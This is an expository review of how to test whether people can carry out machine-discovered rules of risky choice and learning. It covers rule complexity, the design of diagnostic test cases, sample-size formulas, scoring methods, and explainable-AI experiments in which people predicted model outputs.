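People can also skip operations that the program can't. The last step of the regression worksheet was to calculate 1 / (1 + 2.7^(−total)) and answer "yes" if the result was at least 0.5. The researchers told people how to type this into a search engine, but the result is at least 0.5 exactly when the total is zero or more, so anyone who noticed this could answer without the formula. Readers can sometimes also skip the formula that turns the values of two gambles into choice probabilities. They need it to predict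 that 73% of people will choose one of the gambles, but they can predict which gamble most people will choose by comparing the two values.

### Keeping track of the past

The rules for gambles use only the numbers in front of the reader. But many machine-found rules describe how people learn over a series of choices, so a reader applying one must remember what has happened so far. Oprea (2020), in *What Makes a Rule Complex?*, measured how hard this is for people.

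Oprea described rules as *finite automata*, simple models of algorithms from computer science. They have the following parts:

- A ***state*** is what the person has to keep in mind about the past. It determines the current response and what the person should do after each possible event.
- A ***transition*** is a move from one state to another, or back to the same one, when a particular event happens.
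- An ***absorbing state*** is one that the person never leaves. After reaching it, they can stop paying attention and repeat the same response.

Two strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma show the difference these parts make. In this game, two players each choose to cooperate or defect in every round. A player who uses Grim cooperates until the opponent defects, then defects forever. Grim needs two states, and the second is absorbing. A player who uses Oprea's version of Tit-for-3-Tat cooperates until the opponent has defected three times, defects until the opponent cooperates, and then starts over. This strategy needs four non-absorbing states, one for each number of defections from zero to two and one for defecting.

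The 275 participants, mostly undergraduates, followed abstract versions of such rules. A computer showed 20 random letters one at a time, and the participant had to type the response the rule required to each. They earned money only if all 20 responses were right. After trying 14 rules, they stated how much extra they would need to be paid to follow each rule again instead of typing the same letter 20 times. If the easy task paid $2 and a person wanted at least $2.90 for the rule, the rule's cost to that person was $0.90. The payment scheme made it in people's interest to answer truthfully.

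The table shows six of the rules, with a and b as the events and x and y as the responses.

| Rule | States | Average cost | Average time | Tasks with a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grim: x until an a, then y for good | 2 | $0.69 | 15 seconds | 1% |
| Instruction: y after a b, x after an a | 2 | $1.00 | 57 seconds | 8% |
| Switch: each a changes the response | 2 | $1.00 | 60 seconds | 17% |
| Tit-for-3-Tat: x until three b's, then y until an a | 4 | $1.23 | 49 seconds | 7% |
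| A four-state rule that cannot be simplified by counting | 4 | $1.73 | 74 seconds | 16% |
| Instruction rule, written out as two cycles | 4 as written | $1.79 | 73 seconds | 9% |

People needed nearly twice as much extra money to follow Tit-for-3-Tat as to follow Grim, and took more than three times as long. Across all the rules, each extra state added about 24 cents to the cost and nine seconds to the time. Each extra transition added about 12 cents and no measurable time. Every new state needs at least one transition, so Oprea counted only transitions beyond that number. Removing an absorbing state raised the cost about as much as adding a state. The results were similar among people who made at most one mistake, so the costs mostly reflect dislike of the work rather than fear of losing money through errors.

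The number of words in a rule is a poor predictor of how hard it is to carry out. Participants' instructions had 17 words for Grim and 18 for the switch rule, but the switch rule took four times as long. In the online appendix to *What Makes a Rule Complex?*, Oprea added word count to the analysis and found no significant effect beyond those of states and transitions. But longer rules also tended to have more states, so the data cannot fully separate the effect of word count from that of states.

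The number of states is also an imperfect guide. Tit-for-3-Tat and the other four-state rule in the table have the same number of transitions, but people can follow Tit-for-3-Tat by counting to three. A simple count does not help with the other rule because it changes the response at every step.

The instruction and switch rules cost the same, but people made mistakes twice as often with the switch rule. With the instruction rule, the latest letter determines the response, so a person who misses a letter can respond correctly again after the next one. With the switch rule, a person who misses an "a" gives the wrong response until they miss another. To predict how often readers will make mistakes, a researcher therefore needs to consider what happens after a single slip, as well as how many things readers must remember. Kendall and Oprea later found that the switch rule is also much harder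 to discover from examples, as its higher partition complexity would suggest.

### Finding the easier version

The last rule in the table gives the same responses as the instruction rule. Its instructions go through the cycle from x to y and back twice before starting over. A person who noticed this could follow the two-state version instead. But participants demanded $1.79 for the long version and $1.00 for the short one, so on average they seem to have followed the rule as written.

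This matters for computer-written rules because automated searches often leave unnecessary steps in their programs. If a shorter version gives the same outputs, the researcher has to find it before the test, since readers probably won't. The same goes for the 37% shortcut in prospect theory.

Practice also reduces the cost. Some participants followed one of the two costliest rules ten times in a row, and by the end they took about a third less time. Among those who initially made almost no mistakes, the cost of repeating the rule fell by 48 cents, as much as if the rule had two fewer states. But when Oprea changed the rule's letters and kept its structure, the cost fell by only about half as much, and nearly all the time savings disappeared. A reader who has practiced a rule in one notation may have to relearn most of it in another.

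In a version closer to forward simulation, 54 participants saw all 20 events at once and had to work out only the last response, without typing the others. Running the rule in their heads added about 30 cents to the cost, more than an extra state did, and 17 seconds to the time. It did not significantly increase mistakes, but this comparison favors the mental version because a guess at the final letter would be right half the time, while someone typing the whole sequence had to get 20 letters right. For people who were typing, hiding all but the latest event and response made no significant difference.

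When tracking states is a burden, people may switch to an easier rule. Banovetz and Oprea (2022), in *Complexity and Procedural Choice*, had people choose repeatedly between two options. Whichever option a person tried first always paid 0.65. The other paid a fixed amount that was equally likely to be 0, 0.65 or 1. The best procedure is to try the other option immediately and go back only if it pays 0, which takes four states in its general form. In a typical task, fewer than half of the participants did this when they had to remember their own choices and payoffs. Many of the others consistently used simpler procedures, such as never trying the second option. When the computer kept track for them, as many as 90% of participants used the best procedure.

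Readers in a simulation test might also apply an easier rule consistently instead of making random errors in the one they were given. A worksheet for recording past results could prevent this, but the researcher would then be testing whether people can use the rule with a worksheet.

States are harder to count in most learning models. The program that Wang and colleagues found for rock-paper-scissors carries 33 numbers from one round to the next, and each can take a vast range of values. Even Ji-An and colleagues' one-unit network has no short list of states, because its one number can take any value. A reader can still use it fairly easily, with only that number to write down. For such models, how many numbers a reader must carry forward is probably a better guide to difficulty than how many states there are. Oprea's participants also did no arithmetic to find out which event had happened,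 and Oprea expects rules to be harder to carry out when people have to calculate.

### Looking up definitions

Some rules require no arithmetic or memory of past events, but readers have to search the page for the parts that apply. A *decision set* is a list of independent if-then rules. Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Human Evaluation of Models Built for Interpretability*, tested what makes these lists slow to use.

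The experimenters told participants that a computer had learned aliens' preferences for either food or medicines. Using aliens kept participants from relying on what they already knew. In the simulation task, participants read a decision set and a description of an alien, then named something that would suit it. In other tasks, they checked a recommendation or decided whether changing one fact about the alien would change the result of that check.

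Lage and colleagues varied three things:

- **Size:** The decision set had two, five or ten lines, and the result of each rule had two or five terms.
- **Cognitive chunks:** These are combinations of conditions that a rule treats as a unit. The decision set had one, three or five, and either gave each a name and defined it separately or wrote out its conditions wherever they applied.
- **Repeated terms:** The facts about the alien appeared between two and five times in the decision set.

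Chunks slowed people down most, by about six seconds each. An extra line added about one second and an extra term in a result added about two, but the effect of size was statistically significant in only one of the two settings. Repeated terms had no significant effect on time in either setting.

Readers also took longer when a chunk had its own name and definition, about 13 seconds longer with the medicines and eight with the food. Lage and colleagues had expected names to help. For a rule about gambles, this suggests writing "if the chance of winning is below 10% and the prize is over $1,000" instead of "if the gamble is a long shot" with a definition elsewhere. Names might still help when the concept is familiar or comes up often, but the researchers left that question for later work.

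None of the three kinds of complexity had a significant effect on accuracy. The researchers had told people to put accuracy before speed, and they think this is why complexity slowed people down rather than making them less accurate. A short time limit could therefore cause errors among people who would have answered correctly given more time. Questions about a changed fact took nine to 21 seconds longer than simulation questions, and people usually got fewer of them right.

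More than half of the 900 people recruited did not meet the requirements for the analysis, mostly because they failed the practice questions. The results therefore describe people who could already handle this kind of logic. Other readers might be slower, and they might make more mistakes with complex rules even when told to take their time.

### Choosing a measure

There is only weak evidence that a formula's length reflects how difficult it is, though researchers often use it as a measure of difficulty. Kettner, Heinrich and colleagues (2022), in *Reverse-Engineering of Boolean Concepts*, reanalyzed an experiment in which 28 students worked out which settings of three switches turned on a light, and then described the rule. The researchers tried to predict which rules each student would describe correctly. Predictions based on the length of the shortest equivalent formula were right 84.5%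 of the time, compared with 82.5% for assuming that every student was always correct. The best measure, based on how many cases people have to hold in mind, reached 87.6%, which was still not significantly better than that assumption. The students also had to discover the rules, which is a different task from carrying out a given rule.

The number of parameters is no better a guide to how much work a rule takes to carry out. Brandstätter and colleagues count five adjustable parameters in the full version of prospect theory, which covers losses as well as gains. A weighted sum of five ratings has just as many, but anyone who can multiply and add can use it. None of these experiments varied the number of parameters on its own.

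Halstead effort, the measure of code that Wang and colleagues used, has a similar weakness because it ignores how hard each operation is for a person to carry out. For a rule about gambles, the most useful starting point is a weighted operation count, with a separate note of any step that needs a calculator. For a rule about learning, the researcher also needs to count what the reader must remember from one trial to the next.

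| Measure | What it predicts about human use | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Formula length | Little on its own: word count had no significant effect beyond states and transitions | Hard arithmetic and the need to keep paying attention |
| Number of parameters | Not tested separately, though each parameter is another number to read | What the reader has to do with each number |
| Number of states | How much people want to avoid a rule and how long it takes, but mistakes only weakly | Arithmetic, and shortcuts such as counting |
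| Number of operations | Time, especially when each operation has its own weight, and accuracy for decision trees | Memory demands, and steps that people can skip |

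## Choosing test cases and scoring the answers

The simplest test is to give readers the rule and some randomly drawn gambles, then count their correct predictions. When the rule is about human choice, readers can often do well on this test by ignoring the rule and answering with what they would choose themselves. The better the rule describes people, the more often this works.

### Finding out what readers would guess anyway

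In *Deciding to simulate*, Stuchlý, Bavard and Gluth (2026) tested whether people predict others' risky choices by consulting their own sense of value. Participants first chose repeatedly between a sure payoff and a gamble. One group saw mostly gambles with a high chance of paying, and the other saw mostly gambles with a low chance. Both groups then predicted what an average person would do with gambles whose chances fell in between. The group that had seen mostly low-chance gambles predicted more risk-taking. This suggests that participants relied on their own sense of value, which the earlier gambles had shifted. However, the shift in their own later choices was weaker and not quite statistically significant (p = 0.076).

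The order of the cases can therefore affect the answers, so a researcher should randomize it. Stuchlý and colleagues also found the effect when people predicted a cautious person, but not when they predicted a risk-seeking one. If a rule leads to riskier choices than most people would make, readers may not guess from their own preferences.

Records of human choices can't show what readers would guess, because people make systematic mistakes about each other. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Why Can't We Accurately Predict Others' Decisions?*, found that people overestimated how cautious others were about small chances of a gain and underestimated it for large chances. The pattern reversed for losses. Studies also disagree about whether people generally think others take more risks than they do themselves. In *Policy shaping based on the learned preferences of others*, people's first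 guesses about strangers were riskier than their own expected choices, though the difference was barely significant (p = 0.0495). *Risk Preferences and Predictions about Others* cites several studies that found the opposite.

The researcher has to measure the no-explanation baseline directly. Readers with and without the rule should both predict what the model will pick. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, told participants to predict a "robot's" answers and not to give their own opinions.

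The baseline group should see the same examples as the group given the rule. If only the readers with the rule see examples, their advantage could come from either the rule or the examples. Hase and Bansal showed people 16 examples of a model's outputs, tested them, and tested them again after adding explanations to the same examples, so any improvement was due to the explanations. The examples should not be reused as test cases, since readers could remember the answers.

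### Picking cases where the rule and the guess differ

A *diagnostic case* is a test case on which the rule and a reader's unaided guess give different answers. Suppose the choice is between a 50% chance of $100 and a sure $40. This is probably diagnostic for the expected value rule, which picks the gamble, because most people would guess the $40. It isn't diagnostic for the priority heuristic, which also picks the $40. Raising the chance to 90% probably makes the case diagnostic for the priority heuristic, because the heuristic still picks the $40 and most people would guess the gamble.

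Suppose a rule and unaided guessing give the same answer on 85 of 100 random gambles. A reader who ignores the rule scores 85%. A second reader, who gets those 85 right and follows the rule on 60% of the other 15, scores 94%. The table compares these scores with what the two readers would get if half of the gambles were diagnostic, meaning that the rule and guessing give different answers.

| Test set | Diagnostic cases | Reader who ignores the rule | Reader who follows it on 60% of diagnostic cases |
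|---|---|---|---|
| Random gambles | 15 of 100 | 85% | 94% |
| Half diagnostic | 50 of 100 | 50% | 80% |

A score of 94% looks like near-mastery, but this reader gets four in ten of the diagnostic cases wrong.

If every case is diagnostic, a reader can get them all right by giving the opposite of their own guess. If half of the cases are diagnostic, a reader scores 50% whether they give their guess or reverse it. The researcher should also balance the rule's outputs, because if the rule picks the sure amount in 80% of the cases, a reader who always gives that answer scores 80%.

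The researcher can estimate how well the reader would do on ordinary gambles by scoring the two kinds of case separately and weighting each score by how common that kind is. Here the scores are 100% and 60%, so the estimate is 0.85 × 100% + 0.15 × 60% = 94%, rather than the 80% in the table.

To find diagnostic cases, the researcher can run the rule on many gambles, ask a pilot group to guess its outputs for a sample of them, and keep some of the cases where most of the group guesses wrong. In a small pilot, some cases will look diagnostic by chance, so the baseline score should come from new people. Picking cases by intuition is also risky. *Designing Optimal Behavioral Experiments Using Machine Learning* (2023) used a computer to search for the experiments that best distinguish between models of how people learn from rewards. The best designs used extreme reward probabilities, including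 options that always paid, contrary to the researchers' initial intuitions.

Hase and Bansal addressed this by balancing the cases the model got right against those it got wrong. When language models stand in for readers, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, similarly advise including extra cases that the model being explained gets wrong. This works if readers can usually guess the true answer. In risky choice they often can't, so the cases where a rule mispredicts people's choices may not be the ones where it differs from readers' guesses.

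### Working out how many answers to collect

Naqvi, Divvi and colleagues (2026), in *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research*, give a standard formula for comparing two percentages:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

In this formula, n is the number of independent answers needed in each group, and p₁ and p₂ are the two groups' expected scores. The 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% significance level, and the 0.84 to 80% power, an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real.

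The random gambles, with scores of 85% and 94%, require n = 7.84 × (0.1275 + 0.0564) / 0.0081, or about 178 answers per group. The half-diagnostic set, with scores of 50% and 80%, requires n = 7.84 × (0.25 + 0.16) / 0.09, or about 36. If readers follow the rule on only 30% of the disagreements, these numbers rise to about 860 for the random gambles and 167 for the half-diagnostic set.

These figures assume that every answer comes from a different person. In practice, each reader answers many cases, and someone who has misunderstood the rule will get many of them wrong for the same reason. Twenty answers from one reader therefore provide less information than one answer from each of 20 readers. To correct for this, the researcher multiplies n by the *design effect*:

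1 + (m − 1) × ICC

Here m is the number of answers per reader, and the ICC, or intraclass correlation, is the share of the variation in answers that comes from differences between readers. If each reader answers 20 cases and the ICC is 0.3, the design effect is 6.7. The half-diagnostic set then needs about 241 answers per group, or 12 readers, and the random set needs about 1,193, or 60 readers. Giving each reader 40 cases instead of 20 would only reduce the number of readers from 12 to about 11, so it is usually better to recruit more people than to write more cases. The ICC is probably higher for diagnostic cases, since a reader's grasp of the rule affects all of them, so using them may reduce the number of readers by less than this example suggests.

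The analysis also has to allow for repeated answers from the same people and to the same test cases. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) had people guess a model's predictions of apartment prices, then analyzed their guesses with a statistical model that gave each participant their own tendency to guess high or low. Hase and Bansal repeatedly resampled both their participants and their test cases to see how much the results varied. Resampling the cases matters because a few odd gambles can change everyone's score.

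### Keeping three scores apart

A reader's answers can be right or wrong in more than one way, so the researcher needs three scores:

- **Reader against rule** is simulation accuracy. A low score means that readers could not apply the rule, or did not try to.
- **Rule against network** is fidelity. The researcher can calculate it without any readers, and a low score means that the rule is a poor description of the network.
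- **Reader against human choices** measures how well readers predict people, and is the only one of these scores that the noise ceiling limits for a perfect reader.

Suppose the rule is the priority heuristic and the test case is a choice between a 90% chance of $100 and a sure $40. The rule picks the $40, but the network and most people pick the gamble. A reader who answers "the gamble" is wrong by the first score and right by the third. The rule is wrong by the second.

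High scores on the first two comparisons don't guarantee that readers can predict the network equally well. If readers match the rule on 90% of cases, the rule matches the network on 90%, and the errors are independent, then both match on 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of cases and both fail on 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%. With only two possible outputs, the reader also agrees with the network when both fail, which brings their agreement to 82%.

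If the errors are not independent, agreement can be anywhere from 80% to 100%. It might well be above 82%, because the network may have learned something about people that the rule leaves out, and a reader who ignores the rule and guesses may use the same thing. The researcher already has the network's outputs and can calculate the agreement directly.

Fidelity can be misleadingly high for the same reason as simulation accuracy. Plonsky, Apel and colleagues (2019), in *Predicting human decisions with behavioral theories and machine learning*, report that the predictions of the machine-learning model that won a choice prediction contest correlated at 0.963 with those of BEAST, a theory whose predictions the model used as an input. They argue that BEAST's mechanisms can therefore explain the winning model's predictions. But two models' predictions can correlate strongly because the models agree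 on the easy problems, and a constant gap between the predictions does not lower the correlation. The researcher should also calculate fidelity on the diagnostic cases alone.

It is better to ask readers separately what the rule picks and what they think people chose, so that someone who thinks the rule is wrong can say so. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues asked participants to guess the model's prediction and also to estimate the price themselves. Participants who saw a simple, transparent model were better at guessing its predictions, but their own estimates were no more accurate. Participants in that experiment saw the model's prediction after each guess. In a test of a written rule, it is better to withhold the rule's outputs until the end, because readers may otherwise learn from them instead of from the rule.

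### Scoring probabilities

When a model returns a probability, the researcher can record only which option it favors, but this treats probabilities of 55% and 95% as the same answer. This can change the score substantially. Plonsky and colleagues compared the predictions of two versions of prospect theory with the shares of people who chose each option. The version that always predicted a definite choice had a mean squared error of 0.1406, while the version that gave probabilities had an error of 0.0198.

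Asking for a percentage captures more of this information, and the natural score is the average distance between the reader's percentage and the model's. But this score can reward readers for staying near 50%. If the model returns 60%, a reader who knows nothing about the model and says 50% is only 10 points off, while a reader who correctly identifies the favored option but says 90% is 30 points off. The researcher should therefore compare readers' scores with the score from always answering 50%, and include cases where the model's probabilities are close to 0% or 100%.

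The way of scoring also affects which cases are diagnostic. *Optimal design of experiments to identify latent behavioral types* (2018) recommends choosing the experiment on which competing models' predictions differ most, as measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence. For a choice between two options, this is

D = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))

where p can be the rule's probability for one option and q the probability that readers guess without the rule. If the rule returns 90% and readers guess 60%, D is about 0.23. If the rule returns 55% and they guess 45%, D is about 0.02. Only the 55% case is diagnostic if readers just name the favored option, but the 90% case is far more useful if they give percentages.

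### Altering a case whose answer readers know

In counterfactual simulation, readers know the output for the original case and predict the output for an altered one. For example, the expected value rule picks a 50% chance of $100 over $40. It still picks the gamble if the $40 becomes $45, but not if it becomes $60. If most alterations leave the output unchanged, readers can score well by repeating the original output. Hase and Bansal therefore gave each altered case a 50% chance of having a different output.

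The direction of the change matters too. If the rule selects the gamble over a sure $40, anyone can tell that it will also select the gamble over a sure $30. Raising the sure amount is a better test because readers have to know how far it can rise before the output changes.

Hong and Roth compared seven ways of altering yes-or-no questions by having 28 people predict a language model's answers. Without explanations, accuracy ranged from 36% to 82%, depending on the alteration. Adding an explanation changed accuracy by between −2 and +6 percentage points. Researchers who each used only one kind of alteration could therefore reach different conclusions about the same explanations.

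*Towards a Unified Framework for Evaluating Explanations* (2024) uses another format, in which readers pick from a list the change that would alter the model's prediction. For the expected value rule, the options might be raising the sure $40 to $45, lowering the prize to $90, and lowering the prize to $70. Only the last changes the output, because half of $70 is $35, which is less than the sure $40. Readers may have to check every option, so this format takes more work per question.

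A high score on altered cases shows that readers understand how the output changes near a known answer. They might still be unable to work out the output for a new gamble from scratch, so these scores should be kept separate from forward simulation scores.

### Going beyond the training data

Suppose all the gambles in the training data had prizes of up to $100, and the researcher asks about a 50% chance of $1 million against a sure $300,000. By the 37% shortcut, prospect theory values the gamble at about $370,000, so it predicts that people will choose the gamble. Many readers would probably guess that people will choose the $300,000. Cases like this can show whether readers are applying the rule or generalizing from familiar examples.

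Test cases with sums larger than those in the training data reveal much less about the network. It still returns an output for them, but nothing in its training data would make that output accurate. The researcher would need new human choices to find out whether the rule holds for people at those sums. Scores for these cases should therefore be kept separate from the rest.

It is also sensible to put such cases last. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues did this with two apartments that had more bathrooms than bedrooms. Their model overestimated the prices of both, and they were concerned that people would trust it less after seeing it make a mistake.

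### Deciding on time limits, calculators and access to the rule

**Time limits.** In ten seconds, readers could probably calculate expected value for the $100 gamble, but they would not finish prospect theory's full calculation even if they understood it. A limit makes sense if the researcher wants to know whether people can use the rule quickly. Otherwise, the researcher can let readers finish and record how long they take.

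A high score shows that readers know which calculations to do and, if they had no calculator, that they can do them in their heads. A spreadsheet that already contains the formula gives too much help, because the computer simulates the rule and readers only copy in the payoffs and probabilities.

**Access to the rule.** Readers who can't see the rule during the test have to remember it as well as apply it. Hase and Bansal did not let people look back at the examples and explanations while making predictions, and some said they had trouble remembering what they had learned. If the rule is published in a paper, leaving it on the screen is more realistic. Hiding it makes sense if the researcher wants to know whether people have learned it.

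The researcher should also require an answer to every case, because readers who can skip the hard ones may get a high score by answering only the cases they would have guessed anyway.

### Choosing the readers

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues recruited lay people because they are a large group who might use machine-learning models or be affected by them. Hase and Bansal used undergraduates who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics, since some of their explanations involved ideas such as conditional probability. If lay people can simulate a rule, understanding it probably takes little specialist knowledge. If they can't, researchers might still understand it, and such rules are often written for researchers.

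Decision researchers will probably guess differently from lay people, though. Someone who knows prospect theory may predict many of a new rule's outputs without reading it. The baseline group should therefore also be researchers, and the diagnostic cases should come from a pilot with researchers.

Excluding readers who fail a practice test on the rule raises the remaining readers' average score. It also makes the comparison with the baseline group unfair, because that group has no rule to be tested on and so keeps its weakest members. The researcher can avoid this by screening everyone on arithmetic and attention before randomly choosing who gets the rule.

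## Asking people to predict a model's output

The experiments closest to a simulation test of a discovered rule come from research on explainable machine learning. In them, people predict how a model will classify a review, a photograph or a person's income, or what price it will put on an apartment. The results indicate what helps readers predict a model better than they could from examples alone, although none of these models predicts human choices, and those from 2020 to 2022 are far simpler than today's language models.

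### Explanations of single predictions

Hase and Bansal compared five kinds of explanation in 39 tests with 32 undergraduates, ten of whom took part twice. One neural network judged whether excerpts from movie reviews were positive or negative. Another used facts about a person to predict whether they earned more than $50,000 a year. Each explanation concerned a single output:

- **LIME** approximates the network's behavior near one input with a weighted sum, and lists five features with their weights.
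- **Anchor** gives a condition, such as the presence of a certain word, under which the output will very probably stay the same.
- **Prototype** uses a network that classifies by similarity, and shows the known case that the input most resembles.
- **Decision boundary** shows a series of small edits to the input that ends in a different output.
- **Composite** combines the other four.

The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, when participants had explanations. It groups the same answers in two ways, by type of data and by type of test.

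| | Movie reviews | Income | Forward simulation | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Accuracy without explanations** | 62.7% | 70.7% | 69.7% | 63.1% |
| LIME | +1.0 | +11.3 | +5.7 | +5.3 |
| Anchor | +1.7 | +5.0 | +0.9 | +5.7 |
| Prototype | +3.7 | +1.7 | −2.6 | +9.5 |
| Decision boundary | −1.9 | +5.3 | −0.9 | +2.5 |
| Composite | +3.8 | +0.3 | −2.1 | +7.4 |

Of the 20 changes, only LIME's gain on income and Prototype's gain in counterfactual simulation were statistically significant. Even if no explanation had any effect, about one of 20 comparisons would pass the usual 5% threshold by chance, so these gains call for some caution. The samples were also small, with margins of error of 8 to 13 points either way, so the tests could easily have missed a true gain of five points.

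Participants also rated, from 1 to 7, how well each explanation showed why the system "thought what it did". Composite explanations were among the highest rated for both kinds of data, but they raised accuracy by only 0.3 points on the income data. Hase and Bansal found no evidence that people predicted better on cases whose explanations they had rated highly. For movie reviews, they estimated that a rating of 5 rather than 4 was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 points. That range allows for a modest link, but researchers can't rely on readers' ratings to tell whether an explanation helped them.

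One of the harder cases began with the sentence "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events," which the network classified as positive. In the altered version, "bittersweet" became "teary", "rich" became "vibrant" and "human" became "devoid", and the output changed to negative. Even with explanations, only 7 of 13 answers were correct. Anchor had given "bittersweet" as the condition for a positive output, which didn't help once that word was replaced. LIME had given five words tiny weights, which did not indicate that changing three of them would matter.

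An explanation of one choice between gambles can also fail to help a reader predict another. Suppose a model picks a sure $40 over a 50% chance of $100, and the explanation is that the gamble might pay nothing. The reader still can't tell whether the model would pick the $40 over a 90% chance of $100, which might also pay nothing.

### Showing people the whole model

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues gave participants predictions from a model that priced New York apartments using a weighted sum of their features. One version used only the number of bathrooms and the floor area. The other added six features, such as the maintenance fee and the distance from the subway. Some participants could also see the weights, including $350,000 for each bathroom, while others saw only the predictions.

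The first experiment had 1,250 online participants, about 250 of whom worked without a model. The rest studied ten apartments with the model's predictions, then guessed its predictions for new ones. The researchers built both versions of the model to give the same rounded predictions for ordinary apartments, so the groups differed only in how the model looked to them. The groups that couldn't see the model's weights serve as a baseline with no explanation. The table shows the average gap between people's guesses and the model's predictions for apartments that sold for about $1.2 million.

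| | Weights visible | Weights hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Two features | $132,000 | $206,000 |
| Eight features | $261,000 | $239,000 |

Seeing the weights of the two-feature model cut participants' average error in guessing its output by more than a third. Seeing all eight weights of the larger model didn't help, and the participants who saw them made the worst guesses of any group. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues had predicted the first result but noticed the second only afterwards. Both results recurred with 750 new participants who saw prices a tenth as high.

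Even with two features, many people probably estimated instead of calculating. The model's predictions appeared rounded to the nearest $100,000, so anyone who did the arithmetic correctly would have been at most $50,000 off. The researchers suspect that the amount of detail overwhelmed people when the model had eight features. They also mention that the weight for total rooms was negative, which may have looked like a mistake.

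Seeing the model's weights also made people worse at correcting its large errors. One test apartment had one bedroom and three bathrooms in 726 square feet, and the model overpriced it because it gave bathrooms a large weight. Participants who could see the weights estimated prices closer to the inflated figure. Their estimates averaged $1.48 million with the two-feature model and $1.38 million with the eight-feature model, compared with $1.36 million and $1.25 million when the weights were hidden.

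A later experiment with 800 people used the same apartment and only the two-feature model. The average estimate was $1.43 million with visible weights and $1.32 million with hidden ones. When a message warned that the apartment was unusual, both groups' estimates averaged $1.27 million. This suggests the weights had distracted people from the apartment. In another experiment, people priced all the apartments themselves before they saw the model, and visible weights made no significant difference to how well they corrected its errors.

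A reader who has learned to apply a rule about human choice might likewise fail to notice when the rule is obviously wrong about what people would choose in a particular gamble. Before showing readers the rule, asking them what they expect people to choose may reduce this risk.

### Letting people experiment with the model

In most simulation tests, participants see only examples the researcher has picked. In *Explain, Edit, and Understand*, Arora, Pruthi and colleagues (2021) let 173 online participants try their own examples on models that classified hotel reviews as genuine or fake. People are only about 60% accurate at this task, compared with almost 90% for the models, so participants had few useful expectations to rely on when predicting the models' outputs.

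For each review, participants guessed the model's output and then edited the text to make the model less confident in that output. They could watch the output change as they typed, but had to keep the reviewer's opinion of the hotel the same. Each person tried about 225 versions of the reviews over 90 minutes. Participants saw highlighted words as explanations for 20 training reviews, but not for ten test reviews.

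One model was a linear classifier, which gives every word a weight and adds up the weights. The other was BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. For BERT, the researchers compared LIME with integrated gradients, which scores words by how strongly the output responds to them. They also trained a linear model to imitate BERT and used its weights as explanations. One group saw these weights along with a list of the 40 words that counted most.

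| Model and explanation | Correct guesses of the output | Test reviews whose output people managed to change |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, none | 53.1% | 15.0% |
| Linear, its own weights | 54.5% | 16.0% |
| BERT, none | 57.1% | 12.4% |
| BERT, LIME | 56.4% | 7.7% |
| BERT, integrated gradients | 56.6% | 13.6% |
| BERT, weights from the imitation | 60.5% | 21.3% |
| BERT, the same weights and 40 words | 55.7% | 31.6% |

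No explanation significantly improved people's guesses, even for the linear model. With about 25 people per group, the researchers could not rule out small effects. For the linear model, the data are consistent with anything from a loss of about two points to a gain of about seven.

The list of 40 words did help people change BERT's output. Those who had it succeeded two and a half times as often as people without explanations. A person can push the output toward "genuine" by knowing only a few words that count in that direction, but to predict the output they have to judge how all the words in the review add up. Arora and colleagues therefore recommend editing tasks as a more sensitive measure of what people have learned. For a choice model, the equivalent would be asking readers to change a gamble until the model picks the other option. A reader who knows only that larger prizes favor the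 gamble could do this by raising the prize far enough, and still be unable to predict the original choice.

### Heatmaps for image classifiers

In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) tested six kinds of heatmap, which mark the parts of an image that most affected a classifier's output. In each of three sessions, their 1,150 online participants studied images with the classifier's outputs, then predicted its outputs for new images shown without heatmaps.

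Hase and Bansal's participants all predicted first without explanations and then with them, so practice may have raised the second score. Colin and colleagues avoided this by putting different people in each condition, about 30 per condition for each set of images. One comparison group saw no heatmaps, and another saw heatmaps that marked the eye-catching parts of the image and had nothing to do with the classifier.

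The researchers chose three sets of images that pose different problems:

- **Huskies and wolves:** The classifier had learned to rely on the background, such as snow or grass, instead of the animal.
- **Leaves:** The classifier sorted leaves in a way that is hard for non-experts to work out.
- **ImageNet:** These were everyday photographs, half of which the classifier got wrong.

The table gives accuracy in the final session.

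| Images | No heatmap | Unrelated map | Six kinds of heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huskies and wolves | 62.9% | 61.4% | 67.9% to 84.1% |
| Leaves | 78.6% | 80.2% | 79.5% to 86.3% |
| ImageNet | 58.8% | 48.5% | 54.1% to 62.6% |

The heatmaps helped most when they exposed a simple shortcut. Someone who sees the snow highlighted in many pictures can conclude that the animal doesn't affect the prediction. With the leaves, people learned much of the classifier's behavior from the examples alone, and the heatmaps helped a little more. On ImageNet, the heatmaps made no consistent difference.

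No heatmap method was best on every dataset. Grad-CAM scored highest on huskies and wolves and lowest on ImageNet. Technical measures of how accurately a heatmap reflected the classifier did not predict how much it helped people. The heatmap's complexity, and how hard it was to tell which feature it highlighted, were better predictors of where heatmaps would fail. Similarly, a discovered rule that accurately reflects a model may be useless to readers.

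### Explanations that language models write about themselves

Language models can explain their answers in ordinary sentences, which should be easier to use than weights or heatmaps. Hong and Roth tested this in their experiment with altered yes-or-no questions, which required some factual reasoning. The 28 participants predicted each of GPT-4's answers twice, the second time after reading its explanation of its original answer. GPT-4 was almost three years old when the study came out in 2026.

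Accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%. With about 700 answers in each round, the margin of error on the difference would be about five points if all the answers were independent. Yet participants' average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. Some of the increase in confidence may come from taking a second look at the question, but the explanations seem to have made people much surer without making them much better at predicting.

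Some alterations overturned an assumption in the original question. A question about whether the king of France visited Berlin, for example, might become one about a president. Explanations barely helped on these questions, where people's own guesses were most misleading. People correctly predicted GPT-4's answers 36% of the time without explanations and 40% with them, both worse than a coin toss.

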